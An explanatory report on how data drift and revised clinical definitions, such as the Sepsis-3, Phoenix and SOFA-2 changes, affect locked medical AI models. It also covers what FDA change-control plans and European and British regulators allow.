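# Data drift and changes of clinical definition in medical AI: what regulators and assurance schemes expect, and what happens in practice

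## What is data drift, and how does a change of clinical definition differ?

In medical AI, drift is any change after development that makes the data a model receives, or the meaning of those data, differ from what its developers built and tested it on. If a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients grow older, the model receives inputs unlike those in its training set. A clinical definition changes when doctors revise what counts as a disease. The scans and blood results can stay the same, in which case the model produces the same outputs, but some are wrong under the new definition.

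### Inputs, labels and the reference standard

Developers build most clinical models by supervised learning. They take records of past patients and pair each patient's inputs X, such as an image or a set of laboratory results, with a label y, which is the answer recorded for that patient, such as "melanoma" or "no melanoma". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs are close to the labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the aim as estimating P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. The developers hold back some of the pairs to test the model on patients who were not in the training data. Both training and testing compare the model's outputs with the labels, not with the disease itself, so a good score shows only that the model reproduces the labels its developers chose.

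A label comes from applying a reference standard to a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, defines the term in its glossary as the best available method for establishing the true state of whatever is under examination. Castro and colleagues give a useful pair of cases from dermatology. A pathologist's report on a biopsy can supply the label for a photograph of a skin lesion, or a doctor can look at the photograph and write "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant". Editing the photograph could change the doctor's label but never the biopsy result, so the biopsy stands closer to the disease. Even so, the pathologist works from written criteria for melanoma, and an expert committee can rewrite them. ("Label" here always means this recorded answer, not the printed labelling that comes with a device.)

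### What makes software a medical device

A regulator's authority over such a model depends on what its maker intends it for. In the United States, the FDA can regulate only software functions that meet the legal definition of a device. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and electronic patient records from that definition. It has also excluded decision support that meets certain criteria, including that a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A hospital can therefore use some prediction tools that the FDA has never reviewed.

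European guidance applies a similar test. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*, it covers software intended for any purpose in the legal definition of a medical device, whether the software works alone or drives other equipment. In Great Britain, software also needs a medical purpose to qualify. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, a note by the law firm Bristows, adds that the maker's claims in the instructions for use, labelling and advertising determine whether it has one. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

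The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check devices against the law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the British regulator. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) helps national regulators align their concepts, but its texts are not legally binding.

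### Why most authorised models stay fixed

The FDA defines a locked model as one that gives the same output every time for the same input and does not change with use. The alternative is a model that keeps learning from new patients after release, which device law was not designed for. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely unchanged, and generally requires a new submission for later changes.

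Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists in advance the changes they may make to a device without applying again. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found a plan in only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

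European notified bodies do not currently regard devices that retrain themselves in the field as "certifiable" unless the manufacturer keeps their operation within the scope of the original validation. This position appears in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a joint questionnaire for manufacturers from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, and its German counterpart. Their reason is that learning changes a device's performance, and a change large enough to count as significant requires a new assessment before the device goes on the market.

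Locking a model keeps it in the form the regulator reviewed, including the clinical criteria it learned in training. If a professional society redefines a disease, a locked model continues to label cases by the old criteria until the manufacturer retrains it and, in most cases, applies to the regulator again.

### Three kinds of drift

The MHRA convened an expert group of regulators, clinicians, data scientists and industry representatives to work out when drift amounts to a significant change in a device. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's consensus, which includes a scheme for rating the risk of drift and a taxonomy. The taxonomy compares probabilities in an earlier batch of data (P₁) with those in a later batch (P₂). P(X) describes how often each kind of input appears, P(y)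 how often the outcome occurs or is recorded, and P(y|X) how likely the outcome is for a given input.

| Type of drift | Formula | A clinical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift (the group's "covariate drift") | P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X) | The bulbs in the light boxes behind eye charts dim over the years, so measurements of visual acuity shift |
| Target drift | P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y) | A pandemic sharply raises the rate of pneumonia |
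| Concept drift | P₁(y\|X) ≠ P₂(y\|X) | An expert body revises the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes |

More than one kind of drift can occur at once. In an example from the group, COVID-19 vaccination lowered the prevalence of the disease (target drift) and weakened the link between infection and death (concept drift). All three kinds can reduce accuracy, so a fall in accuracy does not show which kind has occurred.

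The types of drift affect care differently. Under input drift, a model may still rank patients correctly while the number above a treatment threshold rises or falls, so more or fewer people receive treatment even though nobody has changed the model. Under concept drift, the relationship the model relies on no longer holds, and the group's remedy is to recalibrate or update the model.

### Where a definition shift fits

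A definition shift is a change in the criteria, codes or labelling rules that determine who counts as having a condition. Suppose a model uses photographs of the retina to estimate whether a patient has diabetes. Its developers labelled the training patients by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months. Of 1,000 patients, 100 exceed the diagnostic threshold. An expert body then lowers the threshold, and 60 more patients count as having diabetes.

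The photographs are the same, so P(X) has not changed. P(y) has risen from 10% to 16%, and P(y|X) has risen for photographs that resemble those of the 60 added cases. A model that flagged exactly the original 100 cases now misses 60 of 160, although its inputs and outputs have not changed.

That P(y) and P(y|X) move together is a matter of arithmetic. The overall rate is the average of the conditional rates, weighted by how common each input is:

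P(y) = Σₓ P(X = x) · P(y | X = x)

If P(X) stays the same, P(y) can change only if P(y|X) changes for some inputs. But P(y|X) can change while P(y) stays the same if new criteria add as many patients as they exclude. Anyone who monitored only the number of diagnoses would then miss the change. P(X) may also change in practice, because criteria that call for a new test lead doctors to order it more often, and any past diagnosis codes the model uses as inputs will start to reflect the new definition.

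The MHRA group has no separate class for definition shifts. It classifies a change in "label assignment", meaning variation in how people apply an existing definition, as target drift. Changes in annotation guidelines (a new diagnostic criterion, a modified threshold) and in annotation meaning (a new coding system) count as concept drift. This distinction is hard to apply. Rotalinti and colleagues illustrate label assignment with sepsis models that did badly in hospitals whose sepsis criteria differed from those behind the training data, which looks like a difference in definition rather than application. By the arithmetic above, either kind of change would normally satisfy both formulas. Satisfying a formula establishes which distribution changed, but not whether a committee, a coder or the disease itself caused the change.

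Concept drift is also broader than a change of clinical definition. For example, vaccination altered the relation between COVID-19 infection and death without anyone redefining either. The group classes input and target drift as "data drift" but concept drift as "model drift". That grouping can mislead here, because a locked model stays the same when a guideline changes.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines each type of shift by what stays fixed as well as what changes. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The paper's example is an updated guideline that gives the same patient features a different label. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the appearance of the typical case, stays the same. Lowering a diagnostic threshold doesn't meet this definition of label shift, because it changes P(X|Y) by adding patients with milder disease.

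The right correction depends on what has changed. When only prevalence has changed, developers can reweight the training examples to match the new rate, as Castro and colleagues explain. After a definition shift, reweighting would adjust the model for more patients of the old kind, when the additional patients are of a different kind. Castro and colleagues call this "annotation shift", a change in class definitions such that people would label the same datum differently. They distinguish it from changes in the population, in prevalence, in image acquisition and in the way a disease shows itself in the body. They see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about the mechanism of the change, and they expect that correcting it may require recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again, which is slow.

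Regulators' vocabulary is less settled. The FDA's glossary, which is educational and has no legal force, limits "data drift" to changes in the distribution of a deployed model's inputs, which excludes a pure definition shift. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate entries for data drift, labelling errors, and discrepancies between a model's training or reference data and current medical standards. The last comes closest to a definition shift, under the unhelpful heading "knowledge corpora fragmentation or misalignment". *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical systems, uses different categories again and places changes in the "semantic meaning" of data under drift that comes from hospital workflow. A manufacturer's promise to monitor data drift may or may not, therefore, cover changes of definition.

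### Four sources of definition shift

The most visible source of a changed clinical definition is a revision of diagnostic criteria, such as a new HbA1c threshold. An expert body publishes the revision, so manufacturers can read the new criteria and see when they changed. If old records contain HbA1c values, a developer can quickly relabel them using the new threshold, but if the new criteria depend on a test that patients did not have at the time, the developer cannot relabel the data.

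A new coding system does similar damage, though the change is less medical. Many models take their labels from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes in hospital records. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a model developed with diagnoses defined by the ninth revision, ICD-9, may give different results in institutions that have adopted ICD-10, because the two revisions define some conditions differently. Doctors may diagnose exactly as before, but the boundary of a condition shifts when a coder translates the diagnosis into a code.

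Local labelling habits are harder to see because they are seldom announced. One hospital records sepsis as present or absent while another grades it in stages. Castro and colleagues suggest that centres in an international project may use slightly different grading scales, or that trainees may do the grading at one centre and senior radiologists at another. According to *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, variation in coding conventions and documentation practice has the same effect on models that run on health records. Such differences can exist between two sites at the same time, or develop within one site as staff change.

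The fourth source is the labelling tool. Image datasets are often too large for any team of radiologists to label by hand, so developers use software to extract the labels from written reports. The CheXpert labeller does this for chest X-rays. The MHRA group warns that ambiguous wording in reports makes some of its labels inconsistent, particularly "No Finding". *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* notes that the large public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and NIH ChestX-ray14, differ in their labelling pipelines as well as in their patients. A developer who switches tools between one training set and the next can therefore change the working definition of a disease without consulting a clinician. The MHRA group classes inconsistent labelling as an unintentional departure from the "ground truth", and new guidelines and codes as intentional changes to it.

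### The model's own threshold

The MHRA group also counts a change in the model's operating point as concept drift. Many models produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag patients whose score exceeds a cut-off chosen by the manufacturer. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, but also causes more false alarms. The group describes changing the cut-off as an intentional change in the model's "internal definition of truth", and rightly treats it as a safety matter because it can greatly alter performance.

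Changing a model's cut-off is different from a definition shift, although the word "threshold" can refer to either. When an expert body lowers the HbA1c threshold for diabetes, 60 more people in the example above are diagnosed. If a manufacturer lowers a model's cut-off, the software flags more people, but the same people have diabetes as before. In the taxonomy's notation, P(y|X) stays the same, and only the rule that turns a score into a flag changes. The manufacturer also knows about a cut-off change because it makes the change itself, and it can test the new cut-off in advance against labels it already holds. After a definition shift, those labels are out of date. A manufacturer might respond to a broader definition by lowering the cut-off, and might catch some of the new cases that way, but it would need patients labelled under the new criteria to find out how many.

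## What happens to a model when the definition it was trained on changes?

In an invented example, a model reads the records of 10,000 patients and flags 1,000. Under the definition its developers used, 800 of the 10,000 have the disease, and the model has flagged 640 of those. An expert body then widens the definition to include milder disease, which adds 400 patients. The model had already flagged 120 of these, who counted as false alarms under the old definition.

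| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 1,200 |
| Cases flagged | 640 | 760 |
| Cases missed | 160 | 440 |
| False alarms | 360 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 63% |
| PPV | 64% | 76% |

The model's inputs and outputs have not changed, so its scores against the old labels stay the same. Anyone who has the new labels but tracks only PPV will think the model has improved.

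When a definition only widens, PPV cannot fall, because the flagged group is the same 1,000 people and none of them stops being a case. The new sensitivity is the average of the model's sensitivity in the two groups of cases, weighted by their size:

(800 / 1,200) × 80% + (400 / 1,200) × 30% ≈ 63%

A broader definition lowers sensitivity whenever the model catches the added patients less often than the original ones, which is likely if their disease is milder. With a narrower definition, PPV can only fall or stay level, and sensitivity usually rises because the patients no longer included tend to be the mild ones the model was missing. Real revisions often add some patients and remove others, so PPV and sensitivity can each rise or fall.

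### Sepsis before and after 2016

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single test detects it. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that they had no gold standard to check a definition against. Committees therefore define sepsis by things a doctor can measure, and developers label hospital records by applying those criteria.

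The first consensus definition of sepsis dates from 1991. It required an infection plus at least two of the four signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. Patients whose organs had also begun to fail had "severe sepsis". A second task force lengthened the list of diagnostic criteria in 2001 but proposed no alternative, so the definition stayed much the same for over two decades.

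Sepsis-3, a definition written by a task force of 19 specialists, changed the test for sepsis from inflammation to organ damage. An infection now counts as sepsis only if the body's disordered response to it impairs the organs enough to threaten life. In practice, a patient with suspected infection has sepsis if their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rises by two points or more. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, using measurements such as blood oxygen, platelets and creatinine. The task force dropped the category "severe sepsis" because sepsis now required organ damage.

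Singer and colleagues abandoned SIRS for two reasons. Many hospital patients show the signs without developing an infection. And in intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two of the signs, so the old criteria missed them. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* (2026) quantifies the first problem. Among patients with suspected infection, 92% of those who died within 28 days met the SIRS criteria, but so did 59% of the survivors (a specificity of 41%).

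In 2015, a locked model trained on labels from the 1991 sepsis criteria might correctly flag a patient with pneumonia, a fever and a fast pulse but healthy organs. Under Sepsis-3, the same alert would be a false alarm. Some patients with failing organs and few signs of inflammation now count as sepsis cases, although similar patients in the training data were labelled "no sepsis". Because the revision both removed and added cases, nobody could have worked out its effect on the model from the published criteria alone.

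### New criteria for children

Sepsis-3 left out children, and doctors went on using the 2005 SIRS-based criteria for them. *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues, 2024) replaced these with the Phoenix Sepsis Score, which a task force of 35 experts developed from more than three million hospital encounters on four continents. A child with suspected infection has sepsis if they score at least two points across the lungs, circulation, blood clotting and nervous system. In the better-resourced hospitals, 7.1% of 144,379 children with suspected infection met this threshold within 24 hours of arrival. The task force said clinicians should no longer use SIRS to diagnose sepsis in children.

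The old and new criteria select very different groups of children. According to the review *When Fever Hides Fire* (2026), Li and colleagues measured agreement between the two sets at a kappa of 0.161, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For septic shock, the most dangerous form, the new criteria kept 57% of the children who had met the old ones and added none. The PPV of a model that flagged exactly the old cases would have fallen from 100% to 57%, while its sensitivity stayed at 100%.

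Retraining on Phoenix labels is not obviously the right response for a manufacturer whose tool is meant to give early warning, because a committee can have good reasons for a definition that would make a poor training target. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children With Suspected Community-Acquired Sepsis* (2025) applied the criteria to 6,232 children and found that almost half of those who died in hospital had not met them. The score also used data from the first 24 hours in hospital, and an early warning is of limited use by the end of that period. The study concludes that Phoenix will help to standardise statistics and comparisons between hospitals but may have limited clinical applicability.

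Labels that come from doctors' own diagnoses raise a different problem, because doctors differ in how they adopt new criteria and apply old ones. The same review describes SPROUT, an international study in which 706 children had sepsis according to their clinicians, the consensus criteria of the time, or both. Only 301 had it according to both, and agreement ranged from 31% to 85% between regions. The working definition for a model trained on clinicians' diagnoses may therefore change gradually, and at a different pace in each hospital, rather than on the day a committee publishes new criteria.

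### A revision inside the SOFA score

The adult definition of sepsis changed again in October 2025, although Sepsis-3 itself was not rewritten. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised the score on which Sepsis-3 depends. SOFA had not been updated for almost 30 years, during which intensive care treatment had changed considerably. SOFA-2 draws on 3.34 million patient encounters in nine countries and introduces new variables and thresholds for the six organ systems.

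Sepsis-3 still requires a rise of two points in the SOFA score, but the points now measure something slightly different. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the changes. A patient on a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, used to score three points for circulation and now scores two. The kidney score now adjusts urine output for body weight. The lung score can now use readings from a pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen through the skin, and gives its highest scores only to patients on advanced breathing support.

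Zhu and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection in the United States and the Netherlands, once with the original SOFA score and once with SOFA-2. The two versions agreed on 89.6% of patients. SOFA-2 alone found sepsis in 5,103 patients, and the original score alone in 2,646. Switching to SOFA-2 therefore changes the status of 7,749 patients but raises the number of cases by only 2,457, from 36,347 to 38,804, so a hospital that tracked only its sepsis count would see less than a third of the change. A model that reproduced the old labels perfectly would have a sensitivity of 87% and a PPV of 93% against the new ones.

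The timing of the diagnosis also changed. Among patients with sepsis under both versions, SOFA-2 put the onset earlier in 23% and later in 16%. Many sepsis models are designed to predict onset some hours ahead, so their target has shifted for some of these patients even though the diagnosis is the same.

In intensive care, 9.2% of patients whom only SOFA-2 identified as having sepsis died, as did 8.3% of those whom only the original score identified, compared with 6.7% of patients without sepsis on either score. These death rates do not show that either score is simply wrong about the patients they classify differently. Zhu and colleagues advise using both scores until experts update the sepsis criteria. Researchers can do that easily, but a manufacturer has to choose one label for each training record.

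Models that take the SOFA score as an input face a larger change than the 89.6% agreement suggests. A sepsis label depends only on whether the score rises by at least two points, so many differences in the total don't affect it. But a model that uses the total would receive a different number for most patients once the hospital switched to SOFA-2. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score for 30-day mortality* (2026) reports that on the first day in intensive care the two scores were identical in only 24.5% of admissions, and SOFA-2 was lower in 60.2%.

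### One model under three definitions

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes several definitions of sepsis in use at once in the United States. Researchers and model developers mostly use Sepsis-3. Hospitals must report the quality of their sepsis care to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the largest public insurance programmes, under SEP-1, a measure that still relies on SIRS. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks sepsis with a third definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment alongside organ dysfunction. A proposed national measure of hospital deaths is also based on the Adult Sepsis Event, and a revised version is under consideration.

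SEP-1 also involves diagnosis codes. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) explains that hospital staff review up to 20 cases a month that carry an ICD-10 code for sepsis, checking each record for suspected infection, two SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, all within six hours of each other. Staff don't check the records of patients who weren't given a sepsis code.

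Dutta and colleagues tested one model against all three definitions. The model was version 2 of the sepsis predictor from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. The researchers had trained it on Sepsis-3 labels from their own health system, Mass General Brigham. It scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 hospital encounters in 2024. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the alerts could not affect the labels by changing treatment. The patients and outputs were the same throughout, so only the definition could explain the differences. For SEP-1, the researchers used a version of the criteria that a computer can apply to every record.

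| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The PPV and warning times are for a cut-off that balances sensitivity against false alarms. At that cut-off, staff would have to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis under Sepsis-3, and about 17 under the Adult Sepsis Event.

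Dutta and colleagues conclude that their model performed best under Sepsis-3, the definition they trained it on. Its PPV and calibration (the match between predicted and observed risk) were best under Sepsis-3, but its AUC was highest under SEP-1, probably because SEP-1 requires both organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation, so its cases differ more from other patients. The PPV under SEP-1 is low largely because so few patients meet that definition. Dividing each PPV by the share of encounters with sepsis under the same definition gives about 3.9 for Sepsis-3, 5.7 for SEP-1 and 3.0 for the Adult Sepsis Event, the same order as the AUCs. A change of definition can therefore improve a model's results on one measure and worsen them on another.

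For version 1 of the Epic model, Dutta and colleagues also list AUCs of 0.63 under a definition similar to SEP-1, 0.77 under Sepsis-3 and 0.83 with ICD-10 codes. These are harder to interpret because each comes from a different set of hospitals, and the choice of hospital seems to matter about as much as the definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2 across four US health systems, a spread almost identical to that between Dutta and colleagues' three definitions.

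The meta-analysis *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (2026) pools results from many models and finds higher AUCs where the labels came from ICD codes than where they came from Sepsis-3. It offers the plausible explanation that codes correspond more closely to what clinicians have confirmed by a later stage, whereas Sepsis-3 picks up earlier physiological changes, which makes prediction harder. If so, a model that scores worse after its manufacturer moves from codes to Sepsis-3 isn't necessarily a worse model.

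### Retraining after a new definition

The obvious response to a new definition is to retrain the model on patients labelled under it. Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2023) tested this by simulation in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*. They all worked for Dascena, a Texas company with its own sepsis prediction product, so they had a commercial interest in how much upkeep such products need.

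The researchers took 112,972 patient encounters from four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022 and trained models to predict sepsis 24 hours ahead from the previous 48 hours of data. They froze a baseline model at a chosen date and divided the later patients into equal batches. At each step they retrained a second model with the latest batch and tested both models on the next one. The main results are for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had to retrain it from scratch each time on both old and new data. They also tried a recurrent neural network, which they could adjust using only the new batch, but its results were mixed.

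Two of the simulations kept the Sepsis-3 definition throughout. The first compared a baseline model frozen in July 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with one retrained every 6,000 encounters, or roughly every two months. By the end, the frozen model's AUC was 0.811 and the retrained model's was 0.868. The second simulation represented drift without a major event, with the baseline frozen in January 2021 and retraining every 4,000 encounters. The gap was smaller, with an AUC of 0.853 for the frozen model and 0.874 for the retrained one. The researchers judged from these runs that retraining every couple of months, or every several thousand patients, would probably be enough for sepsis.

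The third simulation changed the definition of sepsis. The baseline model learned from the 1991 criteria, but every patient from January 2021 had a Sepsis-3 label. When Rahmani and colleagues added the new batches to the old data, the retrained model did worse than the frozen one at most steps, especially the early ones. The training data were now inconsistent, because a feverish patient with healthy organs was labelled as having sepsis if admitted in 2019 but not if admitted in 2021. The old labels also dominated, since the first batch added only 4,000 encounters to the existing 74,426, about 5% of the total. Dropping the oldest encounters as new ones arrived didn't help.

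The researchers then relabelled all the old records under Sepsis-3 and rebuilt the model. This version finished with an AUC of 0.877, against 0.852 for the frozen model. They conclude that a new definition may call for a full overhaul, since it changes the labels all at once and incremental retraining leaves a mixture of old and new ones. Relabelling was fairly easy for them because a computer could apply the new criteria to stored measurements, but they lacked data for the consciousness component of the SOFA score and had to approximate it. They expect the cost of relabelling to be a serious obstacle in fields such as heart imaging.

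The simulations support the warning against mixed labels more strongly than they support the need for a rebuild. In the second and third simulations, the frozen models were tested on the same later patients with the same Sepsis-3 labels. The model trained on Sepsis-3 had a final AUC of 0.853, and the one trained on the 1991 criteria had a final AUC of 0.852. Training on the outdated definition had therefore made almost no difference to AUC by the last step, so most of the rebuilt model's advantage must have come from its newer data.

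That is less reassuring than it sounds, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and patients sick enough to meet one definition tend to rank high under the other. In the 10,000-patient example, the damage came from how many cases fell on each side of the cut-off, which AUC doesn't measure. Rahmani and colleagues found better calibration after the rebuild, but when they set both models to a sensitivity of 80% and adjusted PPV for how common sepsis was, the models' PPVs hardly differed.

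Retraining on a schedule risks mixing labels from the old and new definitions without anyone having decided to do so. This will happen after a change of definition if the process adds the hospital's current sepsis labels to an existing dataset.

### New codes and new habits

A change of coding system can also affect a model through its inputs. The best-known evidence comes from an investigation by the news organisation STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into how well commercial sepsis models would perform over time. Its technical supplement, *AI Gone Astray* by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, used MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The researchers couldn't obtain the commercial models, so they built replicas from the input lists that Epic and Dascena had published. Their results do not directly measure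 either company's product, and they do not account for any retraining a hospital might have done.

Yang and colleagues trained each replica on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on later periods. The Epic-style inputs included nine long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, which the hospital recorded as ICD codes. In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10. To measure the effect of the switch, they retrained the models without the nine conditions.

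| Epic-style model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with ICD codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with ICD codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

When the neural network used ICD codes, its AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than chance. Without them, its final AUC was about 0.15 higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 was a major cause of the decline, because a model trained only on ICD-9 codes could not use ICD-10 codes. The neural network results are strong evidence for this, but the result for logistic regression, a simpler method, counts against it, because the AUC fell by about 0.08 whether or not the model used the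 codes. Something other than coding must explain that decline, and probably the rest of the neural network's decline too.

The codes added little even when the team mixed all the years together and split the patients at random, as developers commonly do. The neural network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. A developer who tested the model only this way would have seen no sign of trouble. The Dascena-style replicas, which used little more than age and vital signs, declined less, with their neural network falling from 0.723 to 0.707.

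These results describe an older generation of models. Epic released version 2 of its predictor in November 2022, and hospitals now train it on their own records. The older version has fixed coefficients. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 healthcare organisations were still running it in May 2025, compared with 78 on version 2.

In the Boston data, the ICD codes affected only the inputs, because Yang and colleagues used Sepsis-3 for the labels in every period. Although the written criteria stayed the same, the average sepsis onset in the labels moved from nine to 12 hours after intensive care began. Sepsis-3 treats an infection as suspected when a doctor orders both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and over the decade staff took fewer samples in a patient's first ten hours. Two patients with the same illness could therefore have different recorded onset times, depending on the year.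 Clinicians told the team that the hospital had acquired or partnered with several others, which may have changed its mix of patients and therefore its routines for taking samples.

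## Can a manufacturer change the definition under a plan approved in advance by the FDA?

A manufacturer can change the definition if the plan already covered the new one when the FDA authorised it. Otherwise, retraining or retesting the device against a different reference standard departs from the plan and will probably require a new application. A plan never obliges a manufacturer to make a change, so a device can keep using an outdated definition without breaching the plan.

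### The legal basis

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a 510(k). In this application for moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, according to the Congressional Research Service. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA). A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA defines a new type of device and sets rules for it.

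The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer of a PMA device must submit a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily meet either test.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Predetermined change control plans for devices*), which Congress added in December 2022, exempts a manufacturer from filing a supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. A parallel rule covers 510(k) devices. The FDA may set performance requirements for the planned changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

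One condition in the section is a poor fit for changes of definition. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the FDA may approve a plan for a PMA device "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". Planned changes are therefore optional improvements. A company would undermine its own request if it argued that new diagnostic criteria would make its device unsafe unless it retrained the model. The condition is easier to meet before anyone has adopted the new criteria, because the unmodified device still matches current practice when the FDA reviews the plan.

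### What a plan contains

The FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding. The agency issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It replaced a December 2024 version with the same title. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the December version allowed much the same types of modification as the 2023 draft. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan in the August version, with the decision flowchart and six worked examples on the same pages as before. The August revision was probably light, so the December wording is still a reasonable guide to the FDA's position.

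A plan begins with a description of modifications, a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Suppose a company wants to retrain its sepsis model on newer patients to reduce false alarms. It would state the target, give its reasons and say how often it expects to release updates. It would also say whether software or staff will make the change, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. Changes the FDA considers suitable include improvements in measured performance after retraining, new sources or types of input, and use in a particular group within the authorised population.

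The modification protocol then sets out the method for each change. The first of its four components is data management. In it, the company explains how it will collect new patient records, establish the true answer for each patient (the reference standard), and keep the test data away from the people who train the model.

In the plan's retraining component, the manufacturer specifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. The FDA's examples of triggers are a certain quantity of new data, a fixed interval, and an observed drift. The manufacturer has to decide what counts as drift and how to measure it. If it monitors only the model's inputs, a change of definition will not trigger retraining. If it compares the model's outputs with current diagnoses, a new definition might trigger retraining, but the protocol still fixes the reference standard for the new training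 data, so the manufacturer could end up retraining the model on the old definition.

The company chooses its performance metrics, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares the retrained model with both the original and the most recent release, and checks that other aspects of performance have not worsened. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the false alarm rate must fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the model misses a pass mark and the company cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and withhold the update.

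Update procedures cover release, changes to the printed labelling, communication with users, monitoring and any return to an earlier version. For these procedures, the FDA asks, among other things, whether the company will rerun earlier patients' data through the updated model if it can, and whether it will tell users when the result differs in a clinically meaningful way. That question is especially relevant when the definition changes.

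In the last part of the plan, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change compared with leaving the device unmodified. The assessment covers bias as well as direct harm, and includes how the changes might interact if the manufacturer makes all of them.

### The decision path

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer checks each proposed change against it. If the description of modifications lists the change, and the manufacturer has followed the protocol's methods and met its specifications, it documents the change in its quality system and releases it without asking the FDA.

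If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules for device changes apply, and these may or may not require a new application. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, the FDA says a new application is probably needed, because plans contain only changes that would generally need one without a plan.

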